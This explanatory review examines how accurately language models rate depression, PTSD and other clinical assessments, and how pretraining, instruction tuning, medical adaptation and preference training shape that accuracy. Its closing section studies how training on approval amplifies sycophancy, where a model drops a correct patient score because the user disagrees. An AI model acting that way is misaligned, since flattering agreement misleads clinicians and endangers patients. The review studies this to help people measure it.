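# The accuracy of instruction-tuned language models in clinical, psychological and educational assessment

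## Assessment by language model and how the models are trained

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Clinicians, teachers and researchers now try them on tasks that trained people used to do, such as judging how depressed a patient is, marking an essay, suggesting a diagnosis, or checking whether an answer to a medical question is right. The accuracy of these judgements depends on what the model learned from its text and on later training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give responses that people like.

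Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMADRS*, tested 25 openly available models on one such task, using 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each interview, a trained research assistant spent about half an hour going through the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which scores ten symptoms from 0 to 6. For the symptom "reported sadness", the model received the relevant part of the transcript, a definition, a description of each step on the scale and seven worked examples. A score of 0 means occasional sadness that fits the circumstances, 2 means low mood that lifts without difficulty, 4 means pervasive gloom that events can still shift, and 6 means unvarying misery. Odd numbers fall in between. The model had to give a whole-number score for the past week only, explain it briefly and cite the line numbers of the remarks that supported it. Across the ten symptoms,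 the best model's scores differed from the research assistant's by an average of 0.74 points (the mean absolute error).

### What the model judges

The MADRS task involves rating a person's state or trait. Nobody can observe depression directly, so raters must infer it from signs, in this case the patient's own words. A score can therefore measure something other than depression and still look sensible. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of psychological computing, gives the example of a model that predicts depression from sleep patterns but may be detecting fatigue.

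Scoring a person's work is different because the rater has the whole essay or exam answer. Disputes are mostly about the standard to apply, such as how much a weak argument should lower the score of a well-written essay.

A model may also grade another model's answers. For example, a hospital may use a second model to check thousands of replies from a medical chatbot. The second model needs enough medical knowledge to catch the chatbot's mistakes, and may be prone to the same ones. Developers already use models as graders in training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to score some of their own model's replies during its last stage of training. Training this way can pass the grader's errors on to the model it grades.

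### From predicting text to answering a request

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for explaining how language models are trained because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Most commercial developers disclose much less.

This example follows one request through the stages. Suppose a patient says she has felt low every day this week, though an afternoon with her daughter lifted her mood for a while. The user pastes in the transcript and asks for a reported sadness score from 0 to 6. A score of 4 is easy to defend using the MADRS descriptions.

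Pretraining comes first. The model goes through text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token more likely. The Olmo 3 developers did this on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, stresses that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue. Given the rating request, it might write the interviewer's next question, copy out the scale for the next symptom, or produce a number and then invent a second patient. It may have met the MADRS in many psychiatric papers and still not return a rating. (The line has become less clean than the name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data into the later part of base training.)

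The next stage, instruction tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo; the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had about 2.3 million examples, with responses largely written by other models. After this stage, the model typically gives what the user requested, such as a score of 4, a short explanation and the supporting lines. The Olmo 3 examples cover mathematics, code, chat, safety and several other areas, but their published breakdown has no category for clinical rating. Any skill such a model has with the MADRS probably comes largely from the text it was trained on earlier and from the instructions in the request.

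Preference training comes next. People, or models used in their place, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic method, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much a response will be liked, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. After preference training, the sadness score will often still be 4, but with a smoother explanation and perhaps a suggestion to consult a clinician. The score may change only when the user adds that she rated the patient a 2, because a model that has learned to be agreeable may then justify a 2.

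The strength of that pull should depend on who or what supplied the preferences. People comparing two explanations of a depression score can tell which reads better, but those who aren't trained raters are poorly placed to tell which score is right. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 without human comparisons, using a strong model's responses as the preferred ones and those of a much weaker model from the same family as the rejected ones. This stage raised the smaller reasoning model's score on a chat test, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's responses, from 43.9 to 50.6. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge, barely changed, going from 74.9 to 74.8.

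Many recent models are trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as replacing the reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker, which, for instance, compares a mathematical answer with the key and rewards a match. This is the main way developers produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. No program can check a sadness score in that way, so any benefit for rating has to carry over from other tasks. Kebe and colleagues ran one model with and without reasoning and found that the benefit carried over unevenly. When the request contained neither scale descriptions nor examples, reasoning cut the mean absolute error from 1.15 to 0.97. When it contained both, the error was about the same with reasoning (0.89) as without (0.88).

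### Why a good exam score is not enough

Developers often report exam results, but a high mark in medicine or psychology does not show that a model can assess patients. Exam questions contain all the information needed and have an answer key, whereas a patient may wander off topic, contradict herself, or say she is "fine, I suppose". A person rating low mood has to decide which remarks count, leave out anything older than a week, judge how strong and lasting the mood is, and then choose a score on a scale whose steps are conventions. Those conventions depend partly on the written descriptions and partly on the habits of raters who have trained together. The research assistants in the MADRS study had to reach a set level of agreement on separate practice cases before they could rate alone.

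Even trained raters make mistakes. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the clinical-trials company Clario, used interviews that one clinician had scored live and a review team had scored again from the recording. Of the 610 interviews with a quality label, the reviewers had marked 60 as not complying with the scoring rules.

Chen and colleagues go further and call disagreement between clinicians an inherent property of psychological assessment that better labelling cannot remove. That seems too strong when raters have practised on a shared structured scale. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two experts estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms from 187 interviews with World Trade Center responders. The experts agreed almost perfectly,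 yet their scores correlated at only 0.44 with the participants' own reports on a standard questionnaire. (A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) Raters can therefore learn to agree, but someone must still choose whose judgement serves as the reference standard, a choice that has already been made when a candidate takes an exam.

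General ability does matter. Across the 25 models in the MADRS study, larger ones tended to make smaller errors, and several of the smallest were too inaccurate to be useful. In the PTSD study, the best single model was GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, which matched the questionnaires more closely than the human experts did on the interviews that both had rated. But larger models were not always more accurate. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the same correlation with the questionnaires as the 70-billion version (0.426) and a larger mean absolute error (13.80 points against 10.95). The prompt can matter as much as general ability. In the reasoning comparison above, adding scale descriptions and examples reduced the non-reasoning model's error from 1.15 to 0.88 without further training. None of these studies compares exam marks with rating errors for the same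 models, so the size of the gap between exam performance and rating accuracy is unknown. A poor exam score is probably a fair reason to drop a candidate model, while a good one is only a reason to start testing it on real cases.

### What a low accuracy figure can mean

If a model does poorly on the test, or a new version does worse than the old one, the score alone does not show why, and the possible causes need very different remedies.

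A model may lack the knowledge to recognise a symptom in what patients say, and so cannot tell worse cases from milder ones. In the MADRS study, one very small model, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters, was off by an average of 2.45 points for "inability to feel", even though it was given the definition and seven examples. It was off by 0.93 for pessimistic thoughts. This gap suggests that the model did not understand "inability to feel", and the remedy is a more capable model or training in the field. It is worth checking first, however, that the transcript contains the evidence needed to rate the symptom. "Apparent sadness" was hard for nearly every model, and Kebe and colleagues point out that clinicians judge it largely from the patient's face and posture, which a transcript leaves out.

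**Misuse of the scale.** A model can rank people correctly by severity but give them the wrong scores, for example by scoring everyone two points too high. Kaliosis and colleagues show this unusually clearly because they tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters both as a base model and after its later training. They also rescaled the model's scores to bring their distribution closer to that of the real scores.

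| Llama 3.1 70B, no worked examples | Error as given | Error after rescaling | Correlation as given | Correlation after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.79 | 9.42 | 0.147 | 0.191 |
| After instruction tuning and later training | 10.95 | 8.25 | 0.426 | 0.434 |

Rescaling removed about 70% of the base model's large error but hardly changed the correlation, so most of the error came from how the model used the scale. After rescaling, the two versions have similar errors (9.42 and 8.25), but the base model is still far worse at distinguishing between participants. Someone who looked only at the errors could approve a model that barely distinguishes severe cases from mild ones.

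A model can also have a low correlation despite having some of the relevant knowledge. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's correlation from 0.147 to 0.346, so the model already had some ability that the prompt without examples did not bring out. The same examples did not change the trained version's correlation but raised its error from 10.95 to 15.93, which suggests that only its use of the scale got worse.

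Fodor and colleagues found a milder form of the same split in depression ratings. GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, ranked patients more accurately on most of the ten symptoms than a much smaller model trained on 1,100 of their interviews. The smaller model's scores were closer to the reviewers' scores, with an error of 2.96 points on the total score against 4.04 for GPT-4.1, most likely because it had learned how this team uses the scale. Clearer descriptions, examples from the local setting or rescaling can narrow such a gap.

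A model can reach the right score and then abandon it when the user disagrees. For example, it may correctly give a patient a 4, then change the score to 2 because the user says that 2 seems more reasonable. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in this way is called regressive sycophancy. Barolo attributes sycophancy to preference training, which rewards a model for acting like an agreeable assistant, but he summarises other people's research and reports no measurements of his own. More medical knowledge or a better description of the scale would not obviously help.

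An accuracy test that uses only neutral requests cannot detect whether a model yields to users' opinions, because the requests contain none. The tester has to submit the same case at least twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion, and compare the scores. The tester also needs to know the correct score for each case, because a change is not always a fault. Users are sometimes right, and a model should correct a real mistake when someone points it out.

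## What instruction tuning and domain training do to accuracy

In their PTSD study, Kaliosis and colleagues used interviews with 1,437 World Trade Center responders to test Llama 3.1 before and after its later training. The responders, who attend a health programme at Stony Brook, New York, read questions from a screen in a private room and answered aloud, for seven and a half minutes on average. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. The responders also filled in the PTSD Checklist (PCL), which scores each of 17 symptoms from 1 to 5, giving a total between 17 and 85. The model had to estimate that total from the transcript.

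The reference standard is therefore the participants' own questionnaire answers. If someone reports frequent nightmares on the checklist but never mentions them on the recording, a low estimate counts as the model's error, even though no training could supply the missing information. The sample was also narrow, since nearly 93% of participants were men and the average age was 58.

### One model before and after tuning

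Kaliosis and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the "instruct" version, which Meta had trained with both instruction tuning and preference training. The prompt defined four groups of PTSD symptoms, the model scored each group from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the scores into a total. They ran every model with no worked examples and again with three scored transcripts in the prompt.

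| Llama 3.1 version | Correlation, no examples | Correlation, three examples | Mean absolute error, no examples | Mean absolute error, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 0.147 | 0.346 | 31.79 | 15.49 |
| 70B instruct | 0.426 | 0.430 | 10.95 | 15.93 |
| 8B base | 0.178 | 0.251 | 25.44 | 26.85 |
| 8B instruct | 0.316 | 0.218 | 17.21 | 18.72 |

For the 70B pair, adding three scored examples cut the instruct version's lead in correlation from 0.279 to 0.084 and made the two versions' errors almost equal. So much of what tuning added was probably the ability to follow a written task description, which a few scored examples can partly replace. The 8B pair also fits this explanation. With examples, the base model ranked participants slightly better than the instruct version, though its errors were still larger.

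Differences of a few hundredths in correlation should not carry much weight here, because the 70B instruct model's correlation fell from 0.430 to 0.403 when the researchers picked the three examples by another method.

The comparison also cannot show which stage of training caused the difference, because the instruct version had been through all of them. A researcher would need to test the intermediate versions, which Olmo 3's developers, for example, publish. Unusable replies cannot explain much of the base model's poor result, since the researchers discarded fewer than 0.5% of replies across all their tests. However, they used a backup program to search badly formatted replies for a score, and it may have picked up some numbers that had little to do with the patient.

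Further training beyond the instruct stage did not reliably help either. A 70B Llama model trained to imitate the written reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached a correlation of only 0.354 without examples. o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, was more accurate when it worked longer on each case. Its correlation rose from 0.388 at the low setting to 0.422 at the high one, and its error fell from 9.56 to 8.23.

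### What rescaling can and cannot repair

After rescaling, as the previous section showed, the 70B base model's error fell to 9.42 while its correlation stayed low, at 0.191. Kaliosis and colleagues call the method predictive redistribution. It has two steps. One puts the scores through a square-root formula, 2√(y + 3/8), which compresses high values more than low ones. The other gives the model's scores the same average and spread as real PCL scores:

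new score = (model's score − model's average) ÷ model's standard deviation × real standard deviation + real average

Suppose a model's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, while the real scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 12. Rescaling the model's scores to match the real average and standard deviation moves a patient at 70, one standard deviation above the model's average, to 42, one standard deviation above the real average. A patient at 60 moves to 30. Every score is now more plausible, but the order of the patients has not changed.

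The linear step cannot change the correlation at all, and the square root bends it only slightly. (The base model's correlation before rescaling appears as 0.147 in the main results and 0.187 in the supplement. The supplement's figure fits this arithmetic better.)

A standard formula shows why the error can fall so far without any improvement in ranking:

average squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × model's standard deviation × real standard deviation × (1 − correlation)

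Redistribution removes the first two terms and leaves the last, which depends on the correlation between the model's scores and the real ones. For a correlation of 0.191, the formula gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1.27 standard deviations of the real scores, and for the instruct version's 0.434 it gives 1.06. Giving every participant the average score, without using the interviews, would produce a typical error of 1 standard deviation.

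By this measure, a model whose scores are spread as widely as the real ones must have a correlation above 0.5 to beat a constant guess. Kaliosis and colleagues report mean absolute error, which is a different measure, so the comparison with their figures is only approximate. It still helps to explain why redistribution slightly raised GPT-5's error, from 7.89 to 8.49, when the model was given no examples. GPT-5's scores were already close to the right range, and stretching them also made its errors larger.

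Redistributing the scores is still useful because models often bunch them near the middle. A clinic that uses a cut-off of 44 on the PCL may then find that hardly anyone reaches it. Redistribution restores a realistic number of high scores, but whether the right patients receive them depends on how well the model ranked the patients.

The method also requires the average and spread of real scores in the group being assessed, and Kaliosis and colleagues advise against using it when these are unknown. If a clinic's patients really average 50 but it borrows the figures from a group that averages 30, its scores will come out about 20 points too low. A clinic that rescales each year's patients to one fixed average will also erase any real improvement or decline between years.

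### A small supervised model as the yardstick

Kaliosis and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller model that had learned from PCL scores. RoBERTa, first released in 2019, is an encoder. It represents each word in a passage using the words on both sides, and turns the result into a list of numbers. A separate equation, fitted to cases with known scores, converts those numbers into a rating. Llama and GPT-5 are generative models, which read from left to right and write the next token, so they give their scores as text. A generative model can use a new scale from a written description, but an encoder needs scored cases first and cannot explain its ratings.

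The researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the part that produces the score. This model reached a correlation of 0.421 and an error of 8.01. The 70B Llama instruct model had almost the same correlation but a larger error. GPT-5 did slightly better on both, with a correlation of 0.441 and an error of 7.89.

RoBERTa's error is low partly because it was trained on this questionnaire and this population, so it learned where the scores usually fall. The generative models were better at ranking the 187 interviews that people also rated, with correlations of 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-5. RoBERTa's correlation was 0.45, about the same as the human raters'. The raters, two graduate students in clinical psychology, also had some training on the local scale, having practised on 70 interviews and seen the true score after each one.

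Averaging RoBERTa's scores with GPT-5's gave the highest correlation in the study, 0.565, compared with 0.522 for GPT-5 alone in one of its better set-ups. The small model's scores must therefore contain some information about the checklist scores that GPT-5's lack, which is a good reason to keep such a model even when a larger one performs better.

Because the reference was a self-report, the researchers also checked GPT-5's estimates against clinicians' diagnoses in the participants' health records. A randomly chosen person with a PTSD diagnosis had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 69% for depression and 64% for anxiety. The estimates follow PTSD somewhat more closely than general distress.

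### Knowing something and giving a usable answer

Rating a transcript requires several abilities. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models can accurately estimate how common conditions and habits are in different groups of the US population. In one example, a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 asks how likely she is to have diabetes. A model that suggests diagnoses should be able to estimate such rates fairly well before it takes any symptoms into account.

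The researchers took the true rates from large national surveys. In the harder tasks, a model had to estimate the rate of a condition or habit in groups defined by two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income. A score of 100 meant the model's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the survey's. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than a simple guess, such as giving every outcome the same probability.

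Plečko and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of five models (Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek 7B) on 94 of these tasks. In every pair, the instruct version's overall score was equal or better. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks and lowered it on some others, mainly with DeepSeek and Gemma 3. They conclude that instruction tuning makes no substantial difference to this kind of knowledge, and the low scores across models support that conclusion. The best open model averaged 17 out of 100 when the researchers read its estimate from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and 33 when they asked it for a percentage. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving the overall average for every group would have scored 46, more than any model they tested, including two from OpenAI.

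Teaching the rates through individual cases did not work well either. The researchers used the recorded facts about real respondents to write 2,500 short life stories for each of two surveys, and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on them. Diabetes and smoking, for example, were as common in the stories as in the survey. When asked for percentages after this training, neither model improved on any of the 33 harder tasks from either survey, and results on the easier tasks were mixed. Training a model on a few thousand of a hospital's case notes may therefore not teach it how common each condition is among the hospital's patients.

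A model with plenty of medical training can also fail to give a valid answer. Meditron-7B, from the Swiss university EPFL, is a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on medical articles and clinical guidelines but no instruction tuning. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested it on 200 questions from each of three medical tests, wording each question five ways. Meditron gave no valid answer in 22.8% of replies on MedQA (questions from the US medical licensing exam), 22.4% on MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams), and 99.0% on PubMedQA, which asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" about a research abstract.

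Small changes in wording greatly affected Meditron's accuracy on MedQA, even though its medical knowledge was the same each time. It answered 4% of questions correctly in their original wording and between 26.5% and 30.5% in each of the four other wordings.

Hariprasad argues that medical knowledge is not enough without instruction tuning. Her results fit that view but cannot establish it, because she did not test the version of Llama 2 that Meditron was built on. She also cut off every reply after ten tokens, so a model whose preamble used up those tokens would have counted as giving no answer.

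### Medical models against the models they came from

Developers often announce a medical model by comparing it with another system, which may differ in size, design and general training. Isolating the effect of medical training requires comparing the medical model with the same model before that training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models. With three examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

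A year later, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) published a fuller version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. It covered ten medical language models and added questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a note shows that a patient has asthma or what an abbreviation means in context. The researchers searched for the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and examples on practice questions. They counted a difference as a win or a loss only if it held up when they resampled the test questions 10,000 times. They found that choosing a prompt to suit the medical model makes medical training look more useful than it is.

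On medical knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons and lost 34.8%. When the researchers restricted replies to the answer letters, wins rose to 16.9% and losses fell to 14.6%. Much of the harm from medical training therefore came from how the models answered, and had little to do with medicine. With replies restricted, more than two-thirds of comparisons were ties.

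The clinical notes give a better idea of what training added, because several models came from the same starting point.

| Medical model | Starting model | Wins, ties and losses on eight note tests, no examples | On three note tests, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B, base | 7, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama 2 70B, base | 6, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B, base | 0, 2, 6 | 1, 1, 1 |
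| Med42-v2-70B | Llama 3 70B, instruct | 1, 5, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B, instruct | 0, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |

Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1 were more accurate than Llama 2, the model they started from, on most of the notes, in some cases by 20 points or more. Meditron-70B also started from Llama 2 but was less accurate than it on most of them. Meditron-70B was further trained on articles and guidelines, while the other two also learned from conversations or from questions with answers. Jeong and colleagues point out that plain Llama 2 often cannot be relied on to give a proper reply without examples. Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1 had in effect received instruction tuning along with their medical training, and the instruction tuning may explain most of their gain. The two models that started from an instruct version gained almost nothing.

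Clinical-Camel also lost its lead when the prompt contained examples, but this result adds less support than it seems to. The longest notes would not fit in the prompt alongside examples, so the researchers had to drop the tests on which the model had gained most.

They also trained each pair further on questions like those in the test. The medical models were then ahead by 1.6% on average on knowledge questions, so medical pretraining may help slightly with exam-style material, but they had no consistent lead on clinical notes.

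These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a medical version of a current model would compare. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied medical versions of three model families, including the more recent Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5. They identified the changes that fine-tuning had made to each model's parameters and removed them. Average accuracy on ten medical tests then fell from 72.4% to 25.3% for the Llama 3 model, from 80.2% to 74.4% for Qwen, and from 79.3% to 78.9% for Phi.

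The collapse of the Llama model does not mean that fine-tuning had supplied most of its medical knowledge. Without the changes, it got only 10.3% on a test of clinical knowledge with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. It had probably stopped giving usable answers. Phi's medical version started from an instruct model, and taking the medical training out left a model that could still answer, with nearly the same accuracy. (Some of the tests were very short. The anatomy scores move in steps of about seven points, which implies about 14 questions.)

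### Training a small model to reason about psychiatry

Models can also get medical training through practice with feedback. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinMPO, a method for training models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Five psychiatry experts wrote criteria for a good answer, covering clinical accuracy, clarity and organisation. The researchers then trained a reward model to apply the criteria, using 18,569 questions and answers drawn from 4,474 psychiatry articles. The small model writes several answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

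Researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3 on 1,737 multiple-choice psychiatry questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers and training with ClinMPO together raised accuracy from 24.76% to 30.40% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from about 28.3% to 32.35% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A group of 300 senior medical students scored 30.85%. Fine-tuning produced more than half of the 4-billion model's gain, so ClinMPO itself added two to three percentage points.

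The models and the students both scored low, near what guessing would give on four options. A panel of 13 models had screened the questions to create a challenging test, so these scores do not represent performance in ordinary psychiatry. The larger model scored 1.5 points higher than the students on this set, but that does not show that it reasons better than a medical student about a patient.

Many more answers also changed than the net gain shows. Whether a model answered a question correctly before ClinMPO had almost no correlation with whether it did so afterwards (between −0.03 and 0.03 across the four model sizes). For the 4-billion-parameter model, that implies roughly 400 newly correct answers and 300 newly wrong ones, for a net gain of 98. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a substantial reorganisation of how the model responds, but it could equally mean that many of the correct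 answers were lucky both before and after. Either way, a hospital that had checked the old version case by case could not assume that those checks still held for the new one.

The researchers compared the reward model's preferences with those of clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. Where both had a preference, they agreed every time on clarity and 97.2% of the time on organisation, but only 71.7% of the time on clinical accuracy. Training also improved the 8-billion-parameter model's clarity more than its clinical accuracy. Clinicians found its explanations clearer than before in 63.9% of cases, while they found fewer clinical errors in 48.9% and more in 22.3%. Clarity improved about as much on questions the model still got wrong as on those it newly got right, so such training can make wrong answers easier to read and, quite possibly, easier to believe.

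### Choosing between a general, a medical and a locally trained model

For most assessment tasks, a strong general instruct model is the sensible first choice. It can work from a written scale, usually returns a usable score, and needs scored cases only for testing. A base model is rarely worth using directly, even if it does well after rescaling. Where patient data cannot leave the organisation, the choice is limited to open models that the organisation can run itself, and the same order of preference applies among these.

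A buyer should choose a medical model only if, on the cases it will assess, it is more accurate than the model it was trained from. The developer's exam results are not enough to show this. Some of the Med42 models, for instance, had trained on question sets that others use as tests, and Jeong and colleagues left them out of that part of the comparison. The buyer should ask what the starting model was and whether it already followed instructions. If it did not, the fair comparison is with a general instruct model of similar size, because an improvement over a base model may only reflect learning to answer questions. Each model needs the prompt that works best for it, because using the medical vendor's prompt for both will tend to favour the vendor's model.

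Invalid replies should count as failures when choosing a product, since a clinician cannot use them. Rerunning the test with the model limited to valid scores still helps, because a medical model that then does much better may be worth keeping with that limit in place.

A small model trained on local ratings is attractive when the scale is fixed, the patients are similar from year to year and the organisation already has many scored cases. Clario's depression model, trained on 1,100 interviews, matched the reviewers' use of the scale better than GPT-4.1 did. Neither that study nor the PTSD one shows how few cases would have been enough. If the organisation changes the scale, the interview questions or the type of patient, the model needs new ratings and probably retraining. The model also learns the raters' habits, so a team that scores too harshly will get a model that does the same.

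With fewer ratings, it may be better to keep the general model and correct its scale. This only makes sense if the model already ranks patients well and the ratings come from a representative sample of the patients being assessed. If real scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average from a random sample of 100 patients will usually be within about 2.4 points of the true average. A sample of that size is enough to detect whether a model scores everyone ten points too high, but much too small to train a new model with confidence.

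An organisation with plenty of local ratings can train a small encoder, run a general model beside it and average the two scores, as Kaliosis and colleagues did, provided it sets aside some rated cases that neither model has seen. If the average is no more accurate on those cases than the better model alone, using just that model is easier to maintain. Where staff need to see the reasons for a score, the general model has to stay regardless of the result, because the encoder gives none.

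## How training on approval teaches models to please

Nearly every general instruct model has gone through preference training, which rewards responses that people like, and people often like agreement. A slight preference for agreement in the ratings can become a strong one in the model, as two formulas show.

### How a mild preference grows

Suppose a user pastes in the interview that deserves a 4 for reported sadness and adds that she would have said 2. The model writes two replies, one justifying a 2 and one explaining why 4 fits better, and raters choose between them. Developers commonly turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

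probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

When two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Inverting the formula gives the difference in reward as the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38), or about 0.49.

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn more reward, but charges it for moving away from the version it started as. Training aims for the highest value of:

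average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

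If the model agreed with the user 30% of the time before this training and β is 0.25, the reward lead multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.49 ÷ 0.25), about 7.1. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.04, and the agreeing reply now appears about 75% of the time, more often than the raters themselves preferred it. A lower β, which means harder training, has a larger effect:

| β | Agreement after training, starting from 30% | Starting from 1% |
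|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 57% |

Real training only approximates this solution, but the direction should usually be the same.

### When training increases agreement

The example gives every agreeing reply the same reward, which real reward models don't do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic method with a separate reward model.) When the user has said something false and each response either agrees or doesn't, they show that:

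change in the share that agrees = p × (1 − p) × (M for agreeing − M for correcting) ÷ Z

Here p is the share of responses that agreed at the start, and M is the average of exp(reward ÷ β) within each group of responses. Agreement therefore grows only if M is higher for the agreeing group. It grows little if p is close to 0, so a model that almost always gives the right answer at the start is partly protected.

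With gentle training, agreement increases if agreeing responses earn more reward on average. Harder training gives extra weight to the few responses with the highest rewards, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while 19 in 20 corrections earn 0 and the other, an unusually good one, earns 5. Agreement earns more on average, so it increases under gentle training (β = 4). Under harder training (β = 1) it falls, because the excellent corrections get much more weight. A few very persuasive flattering responses could instead increase agreement, even if corrections earned more on average.

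Even when most raters prefer agreement, the agreeing reply may not earn a higher average reward. The difference in average reward is the average of the log odds, in which a heavy defeat weighs more than a narrow win. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 62% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten and 0.5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would plainly endanger a patient. It wins 56% of the time overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of the correcting reply.

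Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes are an important reason, sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the request also rates the response, but they do not test this.

### How much raters and reward models favour agreement

The 62% in the example is invented, and real margins are somewhat smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model score responses from three sets of human comparisons on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Leaving out ties, they chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time. In the formula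 above, that would raise a 30% rate of agreement to about 64% instead of 75%. Voters in Chatbot Arena, where the public chooses between two models' answers, also preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time, but raters in Community Alignment, a newer set with raters from five countries, did so only 52% of the time.

These figures include cases in which the user was right and the model should have agreed. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response still led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena. It led by 3 points in HH-RLHF and trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches flattery. The Community Alignment results support that conclusion better than the Chatbot Arena results do. They also point out that a model trained mostly on conversations in which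 users are right may still learn that agreeing is rewarded.

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and the models scored them. Reward tilt is the average reward for agreeing minus the average for correcting. It was positive for roughly 30–40% of questions, so correcting answers earned more on average for most questions.

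The tilt also predicted how choosing answers by reward would affect agreement. The researchers had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on questions with positive tilt and less common on the rest. The measurement of tilt is rougher, because the agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user and may also have differed in tone or length. The questions also include some, such as "What is your favorite color?", that have no wrong answer.

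A possible remedy, based on the same mathematics, is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. A penalty of 0.49 would bring the worked example back to its original 30%, but no lower. This method requires an automatic way to recognise false claims and agreement with them, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it.

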